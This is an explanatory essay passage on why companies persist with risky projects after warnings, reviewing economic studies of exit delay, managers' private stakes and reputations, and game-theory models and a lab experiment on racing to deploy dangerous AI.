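| Reversing the decision | The company could not easily restart | Nobody could undo the harm, but the company can lift the pause |
| Getting information | Only further work will show what the company needs to know | The company can study the danger while it waits |
| Cost of the wrong choice | Limited to money the company can afford to lose | Far larger than the cost of delay |
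| Future decisions | The company will stop if the news is bad | The company will resume if the news is good |

If the company in the example cannot learn anything during the pause, it pays $1 billion and then faces the same choice as before, so it would do better to decide at once. Since tests before release are an unreliable guide to what happens in use, an AI company may then learn more by releasing its model to a few customers it can watch closely, if the harm they could do is small.

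The case for pausing is also weaker if the company can stop the harm quickly. If it could withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble, limiting the damage to $5 billion, releasing now would be worth 6 − 0.1 × 5 = $5.5 billion to society, more than the $4.4 billion from pausing. The case is therefore strongest for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. It is weaker for a training run, since the company can still decide not to release the finished model. But it applies to training if the model could do damage during testing or if someone could steal it.

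Pausing and continuing can both cause irreversible losses, so the company has to compare how large and how likely those losses are. A six-month pause may in practice be a cancellation if the research team scatters. But if the team cost $500 million to rebuild, that would still be far less than the $4 billion expected loss from a 10% chance of losing $40 billion. Nobody can estimate the 10% or the $40 billion well, however, and a company that wants to continue has an incentive to choose low figures for both.

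### What the industry data show

O'Brien and Folta tested real-options theory on 16,447 public companies in 405 industries between 1985 and 2003. They counted an exit when an industry disappeared from a company's accounts in the same year the company reported income from discontinued operations. They found 4,038 exits, an average chance of exit of about 2.4% a year for each line of business. They measured uncertainty by how sharply the share prices of an industry's firms moved.

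O'Brien and Folta could not observe sunk costs directly, so they used three substitutes. They classed an industry as technology-intensive if its typical business spent more than 5% of sales on research. They rated a firm as more innovative the more it spent on research compared with its competitors. They also measured how closely an industry was related to the firm's other businesses, on the theory that a firm can move staff and equipment to a related business and bring them back later.

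O'Brien and Folta found that uncertainty made firms less likely to leave a business, especially in technology-intensive industries, among innovators and among firms with poor profits. For a technology-intensive, highly innovative business that had little in common with the firm's other activities, moving from very low to very high uncertainty cut the predicted chance of exit by about 93%, equivalent to a fall from 20 exits per 1,000 businesses to one or two. For a business at the opposite end on all three measures, greater uncertainty made exit slightly more likely. The results were as strong or stronger when the analysis included only businesses that were losing money when their owners left.

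They argue that this pattern counts against the idea that managers keep projects going out of bias or self-interest and use uncertainty as an excuse, because the excuse would work just as well where re-entry is cheap. That is a good argument, but it doesn't rule bias out. Managers in research-heavy industries have also sunk the most into their projects, and hopeful ones there can most plausibly claim that success is near. Wishful thinking may depend on uncertainty, in which case sunk-cost bias would produce much the same pattern. The study therefore shows that firms behave as if re-entry costs mattered, but not that they delayed for the right length of time.

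Intel's withdrawal from memory chips in 1985, an example O'Brien and Folta take from Burgelman, shows how a firm can escape these costs. Intel had built its success on memory chips and the future of that market was very uncertain, which under the theory might have favoured staying, but it could move its manufacturing skills and researchers to microprocessors, a closely related product. It stayed for a while after it began to lose money, which Burgelman attributes to the time this transfer took. Intel later became a leading maker of flash memory, so leaving one memory market had not shut it out of another. By the same reasoning, an AI company that can move its engineers and chips to other models or a cloud business should find it cheaper to halt one model than a company with a single product would.

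The evidence on technology-intensive industries concerns companies that left an entire industry, so it fits AI developers less well than it seems to. A developer that halts one model usually stays in the business, keeps most of its staff and goes on selling its older models. Its cost of coming back is much lower, so it has less reason to run losses to avoid that cost.

### How banks delayed

Elfenbein and Knott (2015), in *Time to exit*, studied the population of American banks between 1984 and 1997 and asked whether rational delay, biased judgment or the way a bank is organised explained why banks stayed open too long. They worked out when banks should exit under each theory and compared this with what the banks did.

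A bank may rationally delay its exit because re-entry would be expensive, as in Dixit's model, or because it doesn't yet know how good it is at banking. The banks' exits fit only the second explanation. A new bank with poor results may be badly run or merely unlucky, and more results will help it find out which.

An invented example shows how this kind of delay works and how bias can lengthen it. Suppose that a capable bank has a good quarter 60% of the time and a weak bank 40% of the time. A new bank thinks it is equally likely to be either, and will close once its confidence that it is capable drops below 20%. That confidence falls from 50% to 40% after one bad quarter and to about 16% after four in a row, so the bank closes after a year. A bank that gave bad quarters only half their proper weight would close after seven in a row, so bias would add three quarters to a rational delay of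 four.

After controlling for learning, Elfenbein and Knott looked for bias in the remaining delay. They found that banks gave less weight to bad signals about their profits than to good ones, which a bank that was only learning would have no reason to do. They also examined bank ownership to look for organisational delay, and found that delay increased with the separation of ownership and control, as one would expect if managers who do not own a bank have their own reasons to keep it open.

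Klein (2011), in *More on ACAC*, reproduces the abstract of an earlier version of the study, which reports that a substantial share of banks left later than benchmarks that allow for option value would justify. Most of this delay seemed to come from banks trying not to quit a business that might still prove sound, but there was also some evidence of bias. The later version emphasizes more strongly that all three explanations are needed.

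The finding on re-entry costs may be compatible with O'Brien and Folta's results, though the two seem to conflict. O'Brien and Folta found that uncertainty does not deter exit when sunk costs are low. Banking is not a research-heavy industry, and many new banks opened in those years, which suggests that starting one was not prohibitively expensive. A frontier AI developer's start-up costs are closer to those of the technology-intensive firms in O'Brien and Folta's study, but like a young bank, it does not know its own ability, including its ability to make a dangerous model safe. Delay while it learns what it can do would be rational for the same reason as the banks' delay, as long as it gives failed safety tests their full weight.

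Elfenbein, Knott and Croson (2017), in *Equity stakes and exit*, point out that neither study could identify the best moment to leave. They therefore ran a laboratory experiment in which theory gives the exact best moment. Participants saw a series of noisy results and had to judge whether their firm was high-profit or low-profit. All earned money for accurate judgments. One group also received the firm's profits and decided when to close it, while the other only gave advice.

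On average, the advisers recommended closing low-profit firms at nearly the best time. The owners, who had a stake in the outcome, saw the same information but closed the firms too late. Both groups reacted more strongly to good results than to bad ones, and the owners reacted less to bad results than the advisers did. Having a stake was enough to change what people believed about the outcome. Sunk-cost bias cannot explain the difference, because the experiment had no sunk costs.

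The earlier calculation valued one more stage of work at $1.1 billion. If the managers who read the results of that stage also hold a stake in the project and explain away half of the failures, the stage is worth only $50 million, and almost any error in the other figures would make the stage a mistake.

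## Competitors who would carry on

If a company halts a project, some of its customers may move to a rival with a newer model. Suppose the company in the base example would lose $2 billion of profit on its existing sales this way. Continuing after the warning would lose it only $1 billion, so that is the right choice for its own interests.

This assumes that customers stay as long as the company keeps working on the model. If they would stay only for a finished model that works, the company also loses them in the 70% of cases where the project fails. Continuing is then worth −1 − 0.7 × 2 = −$2.4 billion, and the company should stop. When the customers leave, society loses less than the company's $2 billion, because the rival gains much of what the company loses.

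### A danger that everyone shares

In ordinary competition, a company that stands aside avoids the risks its rival takes. It can't if the danger falls on everyone, as it would if an AI system escaped human control and did damage across the world. Suppose two companies could each deploy a system with this risk. The first to deploy gains 100 if all goes well. Whoever deploys, there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe, in which each company would lose 200.

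| What happens | Value to the company |
|---|---|
| Nobody deploys | 0 |
| The company deploys first | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20 |
| The rival deploys first | −0.4 × 200 = −80 |

If the company expects its rival to hold back, it should hold back too, because 0 is better than −20. If it is sure that the rival will deploy, it should deploy first, because its expected loss is then 20 instead of 80. The danger is the same either way, but deploying first gives the company a 60% chance of gaining 100, which accounts for the whole gap of 60. If the catastrophe cost each company 1,000, the two values would be −340 and −400, still 60 apart. A company with no sunk-cost bias could therefore go on with a project that it expects to do terrible harm.

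Companies are rarely certain what their rivals will do, however, and this uncertainty makes the size of the catastrophe matter again. If the rival will deploy with probability *q*, holding back is worth −80*q*, which is better than the −20 from deploying as long as *q* is below 25%. If the catastrophe costs 1,000, holding back is worth −400*q* and is the better choice unless *q* is above 85%. A worse catastrophe can therefore deter a company that thinks its rival might hold back. Each additional rival makes it less likely that all of them will. If three rivals each have an independent 10% chance of deploying, there is a 27% chance that at least one of them will deploy.

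The argument for deploying first also assumes that the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever deploys. Suppose the company can beat its rival only by cutting its safety work short, which raises the chance of catastrophe to 70%, while the rival would take its time and deploy with a 40% chance. Deploying is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 200 = −110, and standing aside is still worth −80, so the company should stand aside even though the rival will go ahead.

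A company can end up in this position without rushing if its model fails a safety test. The failure shows that the model is more dangerous than the company thought, but it may reveal little about rivals' models. A company that justifies carrying on by pointing to its rivals needs some reason to think that their models are nearly as dangerous as its own.

The company could also pause instead of racing or giving up for good. If it and its rival are equally likely to arrive first, its expected payoff is −50, the average of −20 if it arrives first and −80 if the rival does. A pause for more safety work would cut the chance of catastrophe from its own model to 35%, which raises the payoff from arriving first to −5, but would lower its chance of arriving first to 48%. Its expected payoff would then improve to −44, even if the rival never stopped. The pause would be worth taking unless it cut the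 company's chance of arriving first to below 40%.

### Why the size of the disaster can drop out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, mathematically models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can perform every human cognitive task. The two racers are nations, with the United States and China in mind, though he expects the main result to hold for more racers, including private companies. Each tries to maximize its expected value. The value of AGI, *V*, changes unpredictably over time. The chance that AGI is safe, π, rises with the time spent on safety research, but each extra month helps less than the one before.

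The first side to deploy pays a cost *I* and ends the race. If the system is safe, the leader keeps most of *V* and the follower gets a share *S*, which Tan expects to be close to zero. If the system is unsafe, each side loses *D*. The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

In Tan's model, a side deploys once leading is worth more than following. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels. A side therefore deploys once *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π), whatever the size of *D*.

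Adding a deployment cost of 6 to the example above, where π is 60% and the follower gets nothing, gives a threshold of 6 / 0.6 = 10. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only if the prize exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π, or about 143. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region" because each side races even though it expects to lose by deploying. The prize of 100 falls inside it. If each side lost 400 instead of 200 in a catastrophe, the upper limit would rise to about 277 and the lower one would stay at 10. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the region.

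Tan sets his race in continuous time, but he acknowledges that the thresholds come from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment and would be the same however *V* had moved before then. The comparison leaves out the possibility that both sides wait while their safety research continues. In the example, if both waited until the chance of safety reached 90%, leading would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 − 6 = +64 and following −20. A side with an even chance of leading could then expect +22, compared with −53 if the race ended at once.

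Weeds showed in 2002 that two rival firms may both delay when a technology is uncertain enough. Tan repeats her comparison with marathon runners who pace one another before the sprint, but argues that this restraint collapses when second place is worth almost nothing. In the example, however, second place is worth nothing, and both sides still do better by delaying together than by racing. Their restraint collapses only if each side expects the other to move.

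Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons supports this reading. He argues that the size of the disaster deters a first strike in a nuclear standoff because a side that holds back survives. The prize needed to justify a first strike is (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π, which equals the upper limit of the suicide region when the follower gets nothing. A nuclear war would also harm both sides, so shared harm alone cannot explain why the two cases differ. Tan assumes that a nuclear rival will hold back if the other side does, and that an AGI rival will not.

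Tan also considers a company that thinks its safety work is better than its rival's. Suppose it puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% if it deploys and 70% if the rival does. Ignoring deployment costs, deploying is worth −20 and standing aside −140. The gap is 120, twice what it would be if the rival's risk were also 40%. The extra 60, which Tan calls the saviour premium, grows with the size of the catastrophe, so those who fear AGI most have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan notes that the heads of several AI companies have justified their work this way. Two rivals can both believe they are the safer one, but at least one of them must be wrong.

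### Would a smaller disaster slow the race?

Tan predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not make developers slow down, though some people expect it to frighten them into doing so. It would convince everyone that a catastrophe would be worse than they had assumed, but how bad a catastrophe would be has already stopped affecting the decision. A side that believes it is safer than its rival would even speed up. Tan thinks a disaster would help only if it were bad enough to make governments change what the racers stand to gain or lose.

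This argument treats the warning as news about how bad a catastrophe would be, but most safety warnings are about how likely harm is. That probability affects the advantage of leading, because an unsafe system earns the leader nothing. If a disaster cut the chance of safety from 60% to 30% for both sides, the advantage of leading in the example would fall from 54 to 24. Both would still race, as Tan predicts, and would stop only if the chance of safety fell below 6%. But a warning that applied mainly to one side's system could make that side stand aside, as in the case of the company that rushed its safety work. A public disaster might also change what each side expects the other to do, which Tan's model holds fixed.

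### What would close the gap

Tan derives two changes to the payoffs that would remove the problem. One is a penalty, *P*, on a side that deploys an unsafe system, on top of its own share of the harm. The follower does not pay the penalty, so it does not cancel out when a side compares leading with following. When the follower gets nothing from the prize, the leader's threshold rises to (*I* + (1 − π)*P*) / π. Someone deciding for both sides would count the harm to both and deploy only if *V* exceeded (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*) / π. The two thresholds are equal when *P* is 2*D*. In the example, *P* is then 400 and the threshold is about 277.

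A penalty of *D* would be enough to eliminate the suicide region as Tan defines it, though he presents 2*D* as the penalty that does so. With *P* at 200, the threshold in the example is 143, so neither side would deploy unless the prize justified the danger to itself. A penalty of 2*D* also makes each side take account of the danger to its rival. Neither figure includes harm to people outside the race.

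Nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and after the worst kind no court would be left to collect the money. Tan therefore suggests that each side deposit money in advance and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. But his formula applies the penalty only when the system proves unsafe. If the company were certain to lose the deposit by deploying without a certificate, the deposit could be smaller. In the example, a certain loss of 160 would have the same effect as a 40% chance of losing 400.

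The other change is to give the follower a larger share of the prize. With an equal split, nobody gains by arriving first. Tan calculates that the follower's share must be at least (1 − π)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*), which is 48% in the example. A small share would achieve little, since even 20% would raise the threshold only from 10 to about 17. Whether governments or companies could arrange either change is a separate policy question.

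### When mutual restraint is stable

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the policy institute RAND, reach a more hopeful result with a simpler model in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will build AGI, and it gets *A* while the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of building it. If only one accelerates, the other's chance is *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost *c*.

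Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25%. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline | 60 | 40 − *c* |
| Accelerate | 80 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

If *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each by keeping to the baseline. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 30, a country whose rival keeps to the baseline gets 60 by doing the same and only 50 by accelerating. Mutual restraint is then stable, because neither country gains by breaking it alone. Mutual acceleration is stable too, which makes this a coordination game. Mutual restraint therefore becomes possible when the danger is large enough, with *c* above (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 20 here.

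Tan's cancellation also appears in this model. Against a rival that accelerates, accelerating is better by 20 whatever the value of *c*. Abraham and colleagues state that in all their games a country will want to accelerate if it believes its rival will. In both models, the best response to a rival that races is to race, and the models differ mainly in whether a rival might do anything else.

| Assumption | Tan | Abraham and colleagues |
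|---|---|---|
| The rival's conduct | The rival will deploy if this side does not | The rival is choosing too, and may hold back |
| The moment of choice | Late in the race, when a side could deploy | When each side sets its pace of development |
| The effect of holding back | None on the danger, because the rival deploys at the same level of safety | Avoids the added danger if both do it |
| Second place | Worth almost nothing | Worth something, though less than first |

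Tan attributes the disagreement to timing, since Abraham and colleagues model a choice made before the race begins, while he models one made when the rival is already accelerating. This describes the models fairly, but an actual rival who is racing today may still be willing to stop. Cooperation remains better for both once they are racing, though it is harder to reach because each has evidence that the other will race.

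Second place is also worth more to most companies than Tan assumes. Several AI developers sell similar models to the same customers, and none of them expects to go out of business when another releases a better one. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, restraint would become stable once *c* passed 10 if second place were worth 60 instead of 20. A company that believes the winner will take everything, perhaps because the first AGI would improve itself too fast for others to catch up, should expect a much harder race.

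*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly calculates that mutual pausing is stable once the chance of catastrophe exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. In the example above, where it is twice as bad, the threshold is one third, so a 40% chance is just enough. A reader objected in a comment that a leader who hopes the new technology will let him escape old age may value winning far more than the public does, which would raise the threshold.

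Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states face a trust dilemma, because the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that the race could end in war or loss of control. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge in a model of the race that includes cumulative catastrophic risks. Neither result guarantees cooperation, because two sides that distrust each other can keep racing even if neither wants to.

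Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives. Countries can then agree to restraint and threaten to accelerate permanently if the other breaks the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma above, with *c* at 10 and the same profits along the way at either pace, a country that breaks the agreement gets 70 if AGI arrives in that round, but only 50 if it does not, because both then accelerate. Keeping the agreement is worth 60, so it is better as long as the chance that AGI arrives in a given round is below one half. The threat does not deter cheating when both sides think AGI is imminent, or when neither can tell whether the other has cheated.

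Monitoring can help with this, but Tan warns that it can also make the problem worse. A leader who can see that its rival is years behind has time to be careful, but a laggard who can see that its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize, so that the laggard has less to lose.

For a company deciding whether to stop after a warning, much depends on what it expects its rivals to do. AI companies have said that competitors prevent them from pausing, and some may be right. But that expectation is easy to distort. In the first example, a manager who raised the estimated chance that the rival would deploy from 20% to 30% would have a reason to go ahead instead of holding back. The belief can also be self-fulfilling if each company races because it expects the other to, and neither has asked whether the other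 would stop.

### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this general kind. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company in a technological race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also earned more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

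Only the winner could then suffer a setback, losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had always played unsafe had a 60% chance of losing everything, and one who had done so in half the rounds had a 30% chance.

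The higher the maximum risk, the less unsafe play was worth. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always played safe would get 59 points each. Two who always played unsafe could expect 61 points each in the 10% group, but only 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. If players had to choose one way of playing and stick to it, both all-safe and all-unsafe play would be stable in the two higher-risk groups, much as in the coordination game of Abraham and colleagues. Players who could vary their moves had another temptation, because a single unsafe move was enough to beat someone who always played safe, with little risk.

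Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. In the main regressions, which covered 338 participants from the second round onwards, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time in both groups. Their choices of gamble did not predict how they played the race.

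The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. This group played unsafe 64% of the time, and whether that rate differs reliably from the other groups' rates depends on the statistical method. Either way, people responded weakly to the risk. In the 90% group, a winner who had played unsafe could lose almost everything, yet people still played unsafe more than half the time.

After these disappointing results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people tended to follow their opponent's last move. The odds of an unsafe choice roughly doubled after the opponent had played unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 67%. People who played unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to do so later. This may show only that some people are bolder than others, rather than escalation of commitment. Having played unsafe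 in the previous round did not by itself make another unsafe choice more likely.

The finding in the paper's title is less secure. After both players had played safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe play, but this result was barely statistically significant, and in only one version of the analysis. When a player had moved unsafely and the opponent safely, the estimate went in the opposite direction. In the preregistered model, the effects of the opponent's last move and of falling behind both narrowly missed significance. The researchers describe these findings as exploratory and warn that they do not show that one move caused the next, because each move depends on everything earlier in the game.

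The experiment also does not test Tan's argument. In Tan's race, a catastrophe hurts both sides, so the harm cancels out. In the experiment, the setback hurt only the winner, so a player could avoid it by losing. A test of the cancellation result would need a setback that hurt both players. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play came from competition. That would need a comparison group that developed the same technology alone.

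Participants played for a few pounds over about nine rounds, with no boards, lawyers or staff to restrain them. People in companies have far more to lose and more time to think, but they also have more reasons to win. The size of the effects is therefore a poor guide to how often an AI company would ignore a warning. A laboratory game is better evidence that a mechanism can operate at all. Participants tended to match an opponent's last move even though matching in itself gained them nothing, which makes it plausible that a developer's visible carelessness would spread to its rivals.

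The players could see each other's choices after every round, whereas AI companies see their rivals' releases but very little of the safety work behind them. If a company skips a test, its rivals may not follow its example because they don't know about it. A company that pauses quietly may get no credit, and its rivals may keep racing against it without knowing it has slowed down.

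## Reputation and managers' private stakes

A company may carry on because it fears its rivals, or because continuing serves the private interests of the people who run it. In the base example, continuing after the warning loses the company $1 billion on average. A chief executive who owns 1% of the shares bears only $10 million of that loss. If stopping would cost her a job worth $15 million to her, she does better by continuing, even if she has no sunk-cost bias.

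Economists call it an *agency problem* when one person decides on behalf of others, here the shareholders, who want something different and cannot know everything she knows. Her *private stake* is what she personally gains or loses from the decision. It may include her pay, her job, skills that would be worth little elsewhere, or her reputation for good judgment.

### Hiding a mistake

Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989), in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, describe a manager who buys expensive equipment and soon learns of other equipment that would do the same work more cheaply. He refuses to switch, saying he does not want to waste the investment. They show that a manager who ignores past spending might also refuse, to protect his reputation, so what looks like sunk-cost bias may have another cause.

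In their model, a manager first runs his own small business and chooses between two projects, A and B. Conditions are equally likely to favour either one. He may learn early which project they favour, and if so he picks it. Otherwise he guesses, and finds out whether he was right only when the work is partly done. If he guessed wrong he can still switch, and the expected gain from switching is greater than the cost. Afterwards he closes the business and looks for a job, and two or more firms bid to hire him.

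Talent in this model means being more likely to see the right project early. Nobody, including the manager, knows for certain whether he is talented, but employers offer more to someone who probably is. They can see which projects he chose and what the business earned, but not what he knew or when he learned it.

If employers could see everything the manager saw, a manager who had guessed wrong would always switch. Employers would already know that he had found out late, so by persisting he would hide nothing and lose the gain from switching.

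When only the manager knows that a project is the wrong one, switching reveals that he found out late, because a manager who had known early would never have needed to switch. If he sticks with the project, he looks much like a manager who chose correctly. His business will probably earn less, but bad luck could also have lowered its earnings.

Suppose that half of all managers are talented, and that talented managers choose the right project at first 80% of the time, while the others do so 40% of the time. If everyone who chooses wrong later switches, employers should think a manager who switched has a 25% chance of being talented, and one who didn't has a 67% chance. If each percentage point is worth $40,000 in future pay, switching costs a manager about $1.67 million. He would therefore rather persist with the wrong project even if switching would earn his business $1 million.

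But employers would come to expect this. As more managers persist with the wrong project, persistence becomes a weaker sign of talent and poor earnings start to count against a manager. Kanodia and colleagues prove that every manager who guessed wrong switches if switching would earn a lot, none does if it would earn little, and only some do in between, as in this example.

The manager in the model owns the business, so he bears the whole $1 million cost of persisting. A hired manager with 1% of the shares would lose only $10,000 by persisting to protect the same reputation, so the temptation to persist is probably much stronger in a large company. A company could remove that temptation by promising never to hold a change of course against its managers, but Kanodia and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect firms to ignore such information forever.

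The model also implies that managers have the most reason to hide a mistake when talent makes a big difference to employers and employers are still unsure how talented they are. Managers whose reputations are already settled, whether good or bad, have little to protect.

Kanodia and colleagues suggest extending the model to projects with many stages, in which a manager who discovers a problem later is less likely to be talented. He would then switch if he found the problem early and persist if he found it late. Because the project has used more money by the later stages, he would seem to be responding to sunk costs even if he ignored them.

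An AI manager has a reputational motive to continue only if stopping would reveal something new about his judgment to outsiders. If the company has already published a failed safety test, he has less to hide. If the same danger surprised every developer, the failure is weak evidence about his foresight. His job, pay and attachment to the project could still lead him to continue.

### A private benefit in the decision rule

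Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, add the manager's private stake to a decision rule and test the result on cancer drugs. A company tests a new drug on people in three phases. Phase I is a small trial of safety, Phase II tests whether the drug also works, and Phase III repeats the test on a much larger group. The costs rise steeply: by one estimate that they cite, an average Phase II trial cost $23.5 million and an average Phase III trial $86.3 million. After Phase I, the company should go ahead with Phase II if

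*p*₂*X* − *I*₂ ≥ *A*.

Here *p*₂ is the chance that Phase II succeeds, *X* is what the drug is then worth on average, *I*₂ is the cost of the Phase II trial, and *A* is what the company could get for the drug if it stopped. This is the earlier decision rule in different symbols. The manager, however, goes ahead if

*p*₂*X* − *I*₂ + *b* ≥ *A*,

where *b* is the private benefit that she gets from keeping the project alive. If *b* is $1.5 billion after the warning in the base example, the −$1 billion that continuing is worth to the company becomes +$0.5 billion for the manager, and she continues.

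The rule treats the manager as if she bore all the company's gains and losses, so her private benefit, *b*, has to be large to influence her decision. For an executive who owns 1% of the shares, receiving $15 million has the same effect as a *b* of $1.5 billion.

The private benefit lowers the manager's break-even chance of success from 40% to 25%. The threshold also fell to 25% in the earlier example, where stopping cost the company $1.5 billion in penalties and lost staff. Continuing was right for the company then, while here it loses the company $1 billion, but an outsider would see the same decision in both cases. The problem grows as the project nears its end. Once only $1 billion remains to be spent, a manager with this private benefit would continue even if she thought the project had no chance of success.

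Guedj and Scharfstein expected *b* to matter most in early-stage firms, which have no drug on the market and only one or two in development. If such a firm drops its drug, it may have to close or start again, and its managers may lose their jobs or much of the value of what they know. The drug company iTeos closed after a trial failed in 2025, according to BioSpace's *The 5 Most Painful Clinical Trial Failures of 2025*. Senior managers in a mature firm choose among many drugs and have less reason to favour any one.

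The study followed 235 cancer drugs that entered Phase I between 1990 and 2002, all from publicly traded companies. Early-stage firms moved 61.4% of their drugs into Phase II within two years, compared with 45.3% for mature firms. On average, tumours shrank in 6% of patients in the early-stage firms' Phase II trials, compared with 12% in the mature firms' trials. Overall, about 8% of the early-stage firms' drugs went on to Phase III on schedule, compared with about 16% of the mature firms' drugs.

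The pattern was strongest among early-stage firms with at least $30 million in cash.

| | Mature firms | Early-stage firms with less cash | Early-stage firms with more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that entered Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 63 (45.3%) | 28 (50.9%) | 31 (75.6%) |
| Of those, moved to Phase III within three years | 22 (34.9%) | 7 (25.0%) | 1 (3.2%) |

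A firm short of cash has to persuade new investors to pay for the next trial, and they will refuse if they expect to lose money. If the firm has plenty of cash, it can go ahead without them.

Guedj and Scharfstein found no sign that early-stage firms' drugs promised larger rewards, which might have justified the gamble. The drugs were no more novel than those of mature firms, and adjusting for market size did not change the result. The seven drugs that early-stage firms launched earned an average of $12.7 million in their first year, compared with $99.7 million for the mature-firm drugs that had sales figures.

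Another explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that early-stage firms gain less from stopping. A mature firm that drops a drug can move its researchers to a better one, but an early-stage firm may have nothing else for them to do, so its owners might reasonably accept a lower chance of success. This could explain part of the gap between the two kinds of firm. It does not explain why the firms with more cash did so badly, because they could have returned the money to shareholders. But the comparison by cash rests on only 31 drugs in Phase II, and those firms may have differed in other ways.

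The study also cannot establish that the managers were acting in their own interest. Guedj and Scharfstein point out that *b* could equally represent over-optimism about the drug. A manager who thinks a drug has a 45% chance of success when it has a 30% chance behaves much like one who knows the odds and wants to keep her job.

### Delays at larger companies

Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, find a similar reluctance to stop in companies that had many other drug projects. They studied more than 10,000 clinical trial projects that American companies began between 1985 and 2019. The average company in their sample had 136 drug projects under way. The *Review of Financial Studies* has since accepted the paper, according to Guenzel's Wharton faculty page.

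Guenzel and Liu asked whether finishing one trial phase late made a company more likely to go on to the next. Companies have to register an expected completion date when a trial begins, so the researchers could measure how late each one ended. The average delay was nearly a year. A one-standard-deviation increase in delay cut the chance that the company would then end the project by about 4 percentage points, from a base of 31%.

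This looks like a sunk-cost effect because delays cost money, but a trial may also run late for a reason that makes the drug worth continuing, such as when the company tested more doses and learned more. Guenzel and Liu therefore needed delays unrelated to the drug, so they looked at congestion at trial sites. Hospitals and clinics can handle only so many trials at once, so when other companies bring more trials to the same sites, it takes longer to recruit patients and find staff.

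For each area where a trial took place, they estimated how much the number of trial patients had grown between the trial's first and last years. They used the largest of these figures to measure congestion, because a trial cannot finish until its last results arrive. A rise of one standard deviation in this measure added nearly four months of delay. They then used congestion as an *instrument*, looking only at the part of each delay that it predicted. These predicted delays reduced the chance of termination by about as much as delays in general.

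The method works only if congestion affects the company's decision solely by delaying the trial. Guenzel and Liu found that congestion was not related to the quality of local hospitals, independent estimates of a drug's chance of approval or the number of doses tested. The result also held when they counted only congestion from trials for other diseases. However, their measure covers congestion up to the year the trial actually ended. A trial that overran for any other reason gave congestion more time to build up, so the instrument may partly reflect the delay it is meant to predict.

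Guenzel and Liu also left out trials that failed to meet their goals, so their result describes what companies do after an expensive delay, not after bad news about the product. It supports the idea that time and money already spent make managers reluctant to stop, but it does not show that managers ignore warnings.

Companies with delayed projects started fewer new ones, especially for other diseases. But for rare diseases with few treatments, a delay made the company more likely to eventually bring the drug to market. The additional drugs that reached patients because of delays showed no statistically significant increase in harmful side effects. Continuing the delayed projects may therefore have hurt some shareholders and helped some patients.

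### Reputation or bias?

Guenzel and Liu offer two clues about why managers held on. Delays had a larger effect when the chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price. They also had about twice the effect when the same chief executive was in office at the beginning and end of the trial phase as when a new one had taken over, though this difference is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.057).

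Share ownership should normally make a chief executive keener to drop a bad project, because she bears more of the loss. Guenzel and Liu suggest that it also makes her more afraid that investors will treat the end of a delayed project as bad news about the company or about her. This reputational motive works only if investors cannot tell whether the delay was caused by a crowded hospital rather than a poor drug or a poor manager. Bias is another possible explanation, since a larger stake may give an executive more faith in the drug, as in the experiment by Elfenbein and colleagues.

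The effect of keeping the same chief executive also fits both explanations. A new one can end a project and blame her predecessor, while the one who started it would have to admit a mistake to the board and to herself. Guenzel found the same pattern in mergers.

Guenzel and Liu also compared younger and older chief executives, as the merger study had done. They found no significant difference and concluded that psychological motives probably matter alongside reputation, though age is a crude measure of concern for reputation in both studies.

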